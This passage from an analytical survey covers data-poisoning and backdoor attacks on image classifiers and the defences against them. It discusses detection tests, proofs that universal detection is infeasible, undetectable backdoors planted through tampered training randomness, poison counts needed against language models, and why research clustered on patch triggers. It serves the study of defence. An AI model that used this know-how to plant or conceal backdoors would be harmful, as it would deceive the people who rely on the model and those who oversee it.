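A low result means no label scores high on both networks. Suppose a stop sign has a yellow square on it. The clean network gives "stop sign" 0.80 and "speed limit" 0.02, while the poisoned one gives them 0.03 and 0.90. The lower scores are 0.03 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "speed limit". The result is the larger of these, 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag the photograph. If both networks gave "stop sign" at least 0.70, the result would be at least 0.70.

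The theorem applies to attacks that are effective at a level $r$. In such an attack, the clean network scores the attacker's label below $r$ and below the true label, while the poisoned network scores the attacker's label above $r$ and every other label at $r$ or less. No label can then score above $r$ with both networks, so the test is certain to flag the photograph at that level. Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that, with a threshold of $\varepsilon$, the chance of two clean datasets producing this result is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or 9.75% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The bound assumes that the datasets are independent and that the order of examples within each doesn't matter.

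The definition already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem shows that a successful attack changes the network's answer to the attacker's input, but not that the poisoned training images look unusual. The 9.75% is a limit on false alarms, although the paper treats it as a limit on missed poisons. The independence assumption also doesn't match the experiments, in which the poisoned dataset was a copy of the clean one with some images altered.

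Even so, the test worked well on patches. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a threshold of 0.1, it missed 1.2% of patched CIFAR-10 images and 1.4% of patched German traffic signs. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% of clean traffic signs. The test was less sensitive when the attack was less successful. At the lowest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the test missed 48% of the patched images.

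Gradient matching is harder to detect because it leaves the target photograph unaltered. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks, with 1.1% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% of attacks, apparently counting only successful ones, and had a false alarm rate of 3%. This is encouraging for an attack whose poisons are so hard to find in the training data, but the test identifies the target photograph, not the roughly 550 poisons that caused the error.

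A company with a clean dataset could just use the network trained on it. The comparison makes more sense if the company keeps updating its data and wants to know whether the latest version is safe. Even then, it can't check for a backdoor this way until it has a photograph with the trigger.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue against treating poisons as outliers. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images became more likely to classify other things wearing hats as cats. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, so it isn't obvious that a filter should remove it.

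An attacker can sometimes exploit a backdoor without poisoning anything. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify the whole image as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 network more likely to classify an image as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data.

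These examples suggest that every detector needs an assumption about how backdoors differ from ordinary features, though they don't prove that detection is impossible. Spectral Signatures assumes that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the network's latent space. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may not be. Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that the features a network needs appear in many examples.

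Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

where $g(k)$ is the average output for images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images have it. For example, suppose a network's confidence in "speed limit" for signs with the yellow square averages 40% after training on ten such signs and 46% after training on 11. The strength at ten is then 6 percentage points. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the attacker could have used it as a better trigger, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker one.

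The defender doesn't know which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the prediction for every other image. They searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and usually removed the top 10%. This worked against all eight backdoors they tested. However, few companies could afford to train 100,000 networks to clean one dataset. They also didn't report running the filter on their own hat backdoor, where natural features might be stronger than the trigger.

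Extra poison can make a backdoor's strength harder to measure. In one test with 5% poison, half the poisoned examples were already enough to make the backdoor work fully, so adding another changed nothing and the estimated strength was close to zero. The backdoor showed up only when Khaddaj and colleagues trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of 50%.

### Limits on universal detection

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument. A detector receives a trained network and some clean examples, and must decide whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. Half of the networks have a backdoor, so guessing at random is wrong 50% of the time.

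They then make the task easier by giving the detector the training data and exact knowledge of how likely every possible clean example is. They also require the clean and backdoored examples to come from quite different distributions. Let $\beta$ be the largest permitted overlap between these distributions, from 0 to 1, and $|\mathcal X|$ the number of possible examples. To keep the error at or below $\alpha$ against every permitted attack, the number of training examples $N$ must satisfy

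$$N\ \ge\ -\frac a2+\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{4}+\big(\beta|\mathcal X|-1\big)\,a}\,,\qquad a=\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

This is impractical even for tiny images. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. With an overlap of up to 0.1 and a permitted error of 10%, the detector would need at least 450 trillion training examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

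The theorem concerns the worst case. For any detector, some combination of clean data and backdoor defeats it, but the detector may work well on the attacks a company is likely to face. The bound also disappears if clean and backdoored examples never overlap. A stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", comes close to that condition, whereas a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", doesn't. This may be part of why the first kind of attack is easier to detect.

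The theorem also does not contradict Esfandiari and colleagues' result. Their test uses the attacker's input and compares the suspect network with one trained on a clean version of the same data, while Pichler and colleagues' detector has access to neither the input nor the clean network.

A malicious trainer can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly than someone who only contributes data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who uses the correct data and the correct algorithm but tampers with the random numbers used in training. For certain simple networks, the paper proves that no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with full access to the network and its training data, unless the test can also solve a mathematical problem cryptographers believe is hard.

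This proof doesn't apply to an attacker who only uploads photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces, citing Spectral Signatures as evidence. That evidence looks weaker now that attackers have found ways around Spectral Signatures, but nobody has proved that poisoned data alone can be undetectable in the same sense.

### False alarms and missed poisons

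Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and don't report how often the defence raises a false alarm on clean ones. Abad and colleagues similarly found that most papers don't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. False alarms matter a great deal because poisons are usually rare.

Suppose the street-sign company has 50,000 photographs, of which 250 are poisons. Its detector catches 90% of poisons and flags 5% of clean photographs. It catches 225 poisons but also flags about 2,490 clean photographs. About 8% of the roughly 2,700 flagged photographs are poisons, and 25 poisons remain in the dataset.

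Without an attack, the detector would flag about 2,500 photographs, so the total is weak evidence of whether an attack took place. Even if the detector caught all 250 poisons, they would make up only 9% of the flagged photographs. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to 47%.

The company could delete everything the detector flags and lose about 5% of its data. That may be acceptable unless the flagged photographs include most of its stop signs in snow. Having people check the flagged photographs would save more of the clean ones, but in a clean-label attack the checkers might well put many of the poisoned ones back.

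Whether the 25 remaining poisons matter depends on how many the attack needs. They could be enough for a dirty-label backdoor, since Chen and colleagues needed only about 50. Esfandiari and colleagues got a 98% success rate by patching only 0.01% of CIFAR-10, or five images, in each training pass. However, they chose new images for every pass, and over 200 passes the network could have seen up to 1,000 different patched images, so their result doesn't show that five fixed poisons would be enough.

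If a company retrains only the last layer of a downloaded network, a single feature-collision poison can be enough for the attack to succeed. Gradient matching relies on the combined effect of many poisons, typically 500 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so if a filter missed only 25, they would probably be too few for most targets. Twenty-five poisons would do almost nothing in an indiscriminate clean-label attack, which has to alter most of the dataset to do serious damage. For language models, a filter that caught 90% of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would leave 25, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in their experiments.

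## Why did defences cluster where they did?

Defences clustered around patch triggers partly because whole families of defence cannot be used against some attacks, and partly because patch backdoors need few resources, work reliably and are easy to compare with earlier work. There is direct evidence for these incompatibilities and for the repeated use of the same attacks. The other explanations are inferred from the resources the attacks need and how well they work, because none of the studies below asked researchers why they chose their attacks.

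### How much of the gap was unavoidable?

Trigger reconstruction and test data sanitisation can't work against indiscriminate attacks such as label flipping. In Cinà and colleagues' grid, patch triggers have 59 entries across the six families of defence, while label flipping has 10. These two families contain 21 of the patch trigger entries, which is about two fifths of the 49-entry gap.

Most of the remaining gap comes from model inspection and model sanitisation, where patches have 23 entries and label flipping has none. In the two families that work on the training data, patches lead by only 15 entries to 10. Some of the missing defences may be less necessary, because an ordinary accuracy test already reveals a badly damaged model.

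None of this explains why there are so few defences against semantic triggers or bilevel backdoors, since all six families of defence could in principle work against them.

### The cost of a test case

To make a patch backdoor, a researcher only has to paste a small pattern onto some images and change their labels, whereas a bilevel attack has to approximate the victim's training before it can produce any poisoned data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) made a patch backdoor with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. They tested it on three standard classifiers from a free software library, using 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). With 5–20% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 96.7–100% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage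 points.

Targeted attacks also take more work to evaluate than backdoor attacks. After training one backdoored model, a researcher can add the trigger to every test image, and Khan and Abusaqer got about 1,800 results per model this way. A targeted attack usually aims at one image, so each new result requires new poisons and a newly trained network.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran 100 trials for most of their experiments, but only 25 for networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, so that researchers with modest computers could repeat that test. They found that the original papers on feature collision and Convex Polytope had used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and they attribute these small samples to the computing power required.

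However, the ease of making an attack can't be the whole explanation. Label flipping is even easier than adding a patch, because the researcher doesn't have to change any pixels, yet it has only a fifth as many defence papers. Tao and colleagues' random class patterns took six seconds to make, but they belong to the attack type with no defences in the grid.

Label flipping may have attracted less work because it often does little damage. When Khan and Abusaqer gave 20% of the MNIST training images random wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for logistic regression but by only 0.75 for a random forest. A defence for the random forest would have almost nothing to improve. The patch backdoor worked every time on the random forest, so a successful defence against it would produce a much more impressive result.

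### Toolkits and shared models

The software toolkits available in June 2022, when Cinà and colleagues reviewed them, weren't clearly weighted towards patch attacks, so there is little reason to think that researchers focused on patches because toolkits made them easier to run. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which had the most attacks and defences, included one indiscriminate attack, three backdoors and four attacks that Cinà and colleagues class as targeted (including feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching). A second toolkit, SecML, had only indiscriminate attacks on simple models such as support vector machines, and a third, AdvBox, offered indiscriminate and backdoor attacks on a toy problem.

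ART's defences were more one-sided, as four of the six (Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, STRIP and Neural Cleanse) are also in the patch row of the grid. Researchers with a new patch defence therefore had several older ones ready to compare it with, while those working on indiscriminate attacks had fewer.

The toolkits also had gaps that match those in the grid. Neither ART nor SecML included an attack that slightly alters every training image or one with a semantic trigger. This is only weak evidence that the toolkits caused the imbalance, because their developers probably added methods that were already popular.

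Shared models may have helped model inspection defences in particular. NIST's TrojAI competition provides a large collection of trained models for image classification, object recognition and reinforcement learning, each labelled as poisoned or clean. Researchers can test a detector on these models without planting backdoors themselves. Model inspection is the largest group in the patch row, with 13 papers, which fits this explanation. But Cinà and colleagues don't report how many of those papers used the collection, so its influence is only plausible.

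### Comparison with earlier papers

The repeated use of old attacks such as BadNets and Blended is much better documented. Abad and colleagues found that researchers also kept comparing their work with the same defences. Most papers included five or six earlier defences, and STRIP and Fine-Pruning were the second and third most popular. The newest of the top five, Anti-Backdoor Learning, dated from 2021. If researchers have to compare a new defence with STRIP, the simplest choice is to test both on the kind of attack that STRIP was designed to stop.

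About a fifth of the papers didn't provide source code, which makes their methods harder to include in later comparisons. Abad and colleagues tested only defences with public code that they could run.

Clean-label attacks such as Narcissus can also be hard to fit into a standard test, because they normally poison only images from the target class. The most common poisoning rates in the literature were 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, and such an attack can't reach 5% on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K because each class is too small. But this can't explain most of the neglect, because the most common dataset was CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the images.

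Repeating old tests is useful because results from different settings are hard to compare. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the original comparison between Convex Polytope and feature collision strictly limited pixel changes in Convex Polytope but only penalised them in feature collision. Using BadNets gives researchers a common reference point, but many of them add few other tests.

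Habit may explain why patches stayed popular, but not how they became popular. Cinà and colleagues date the first indiscriminate attacks to 2006 and the first targeted and backdoor attacks to 2017, so patches did not become popular by coming first. Pressure from reviewers could plausibly explain the repeated use of patches, but Abad and colleagues counted tests and did not interview reviewers or authors.

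### Are the neglected attacks too weak to matter?

Researchers might reasonably ignore an attack that works only in its inventors' experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether clean-label attacks have this limitation. They first repeated the original experiments for four attacks with more varied targets and starting networks. They then ran six attacks under the same conditions, with randomly chosen targets, a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value, and ordinary crops and flips during training.

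In one set of tests, the victim downloaded a clean network trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker either had that network or had to prepare the poisons on a different one. In another set, the victim trained from scratch, either on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images or on Tiny ImageNet with 250 poisoned images. The table shows the attack success rates, with a dash where Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run the test.

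| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
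| Hidden Trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

Small changes to the original experiments weakened the attacks. When the victim used a more common training algorithm and cropped and flipped the training images, feature collision succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 19%. Flipping the target photograph horizontally reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Hidden Trigger's success rate fell to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network than the one in the original paper.

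Some of the original attacks were also less subtle than the term "clean-label" suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. A person checking the street-sign company's data would probably notice such an image.

These results support the view that several attacks were less dangerous than they first appeared. But the number of defences doesn't match the attacks' strength. Feature collision has nine defence papers for targeted attacks and 12 for backdoors, although it did badly in nearly every realistic test. Gradient matching was by far the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, yet its type has only five defence papers. Timing may explain part of the difference, since gradient matching appeared in 2020 and the grid ends in 2022.

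The benchmark also leaves out mislabelled patches and indiscriminate attacks, so it can't show that the attacks without defences are weaker than ordinary patch backdoors. Nor does it show that weak attacks will stay weak, since later versions can improve on them. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time in a test where its predecessor, Convex Polytope, succeeded 33% of the time.

Cinà and colleagues criticise unrealistic assumptions. Their criticism applies to many of the neglected attacks, but it also applies to backdoor patches, since few backdoor studies allow for changes in lighting or camera angle.

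Many backdoor papers also assume that the attacker controls a large share of the data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares figures from Cinà and colleagues' survey with conditions in industry. The attacker altered at least 10% of the training data in all 16 papers on indiscriminate attacks and in 20 of the 32 papers on backdoors. Unrealistic assumptions are therefore somewhat more common for indiscriminate attacks, but they evidently didn't stop researchers from working on backdoors.

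### Special datasets for semantic triggers

Semantic triggers take more preparation if researchers want to use real objects, and Venkat Adithya A and colleagues built their own face dataset to do so. Semantic triggers also have no single small pattern for a defence to search for. This fits the grid, where one paper tried trigger reconstruction on a semantic trigger and 11 tried it on patches.

But researchers don't always need a special dataset to study semantic backdoors, since Berta and colleagues made theirs from public datasets. The lack of a compact pattern doesn't always deter them either, because six papers still tried to reconstruct functional triggers. Some researchers may also have tried to stop semantic triggers, failed and never published the results. A count of published defences can't distinguish this from a lack of interest.

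### Do defences match the threats that organisations face?

Researchers might also have concentrated on backdoors because companies feared them most. The evidence points the other way. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose a backdoored model. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.)

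Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have come first because of the publicity around Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its fear of inappropriate recommendations. The sample was small, and ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is newer but provides even weaker evidence, because it surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023.

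Actual incidents don't match the research emphasis either. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only two described poisoning. One answer was vague. In the other, a partner firm's employees felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which is closer to label flipping than to a backdoor.

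The public cases that Cinà and colleagues list also involve no secret trigger. Users taught Chinese and Korean chatbots offensive language, much as they had with Tay, and somebody manipulated a search engine's automatic suggestions. Extremists also submitted pictures with a false, antisemitic label to change Google image search results. That resembles a targeted attack with wrong labels, for which the grid has only one defence paper. However, a successful backdoor is hard to notice, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has used one.

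Many practitioners in the 2022 survey saw poisoning as irrelevant to them. Fourteen said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would have a motive. The first argument is weak because the people who sabotaged the labels had legitimate access.

How companies obtain their models better explains the work on backdoors. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attack through the data requires. But 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties. These companies need ways to inspect or repair a finished model, and the patch row lists many.

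The access figures probably understate the risk from poisoned data. Among the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it. The usual experiments don't represent this well either. Most of the backdoor papers altered 10–30% of the training data, while the practitioners typically took either none of their data from public sources or a large share of it.
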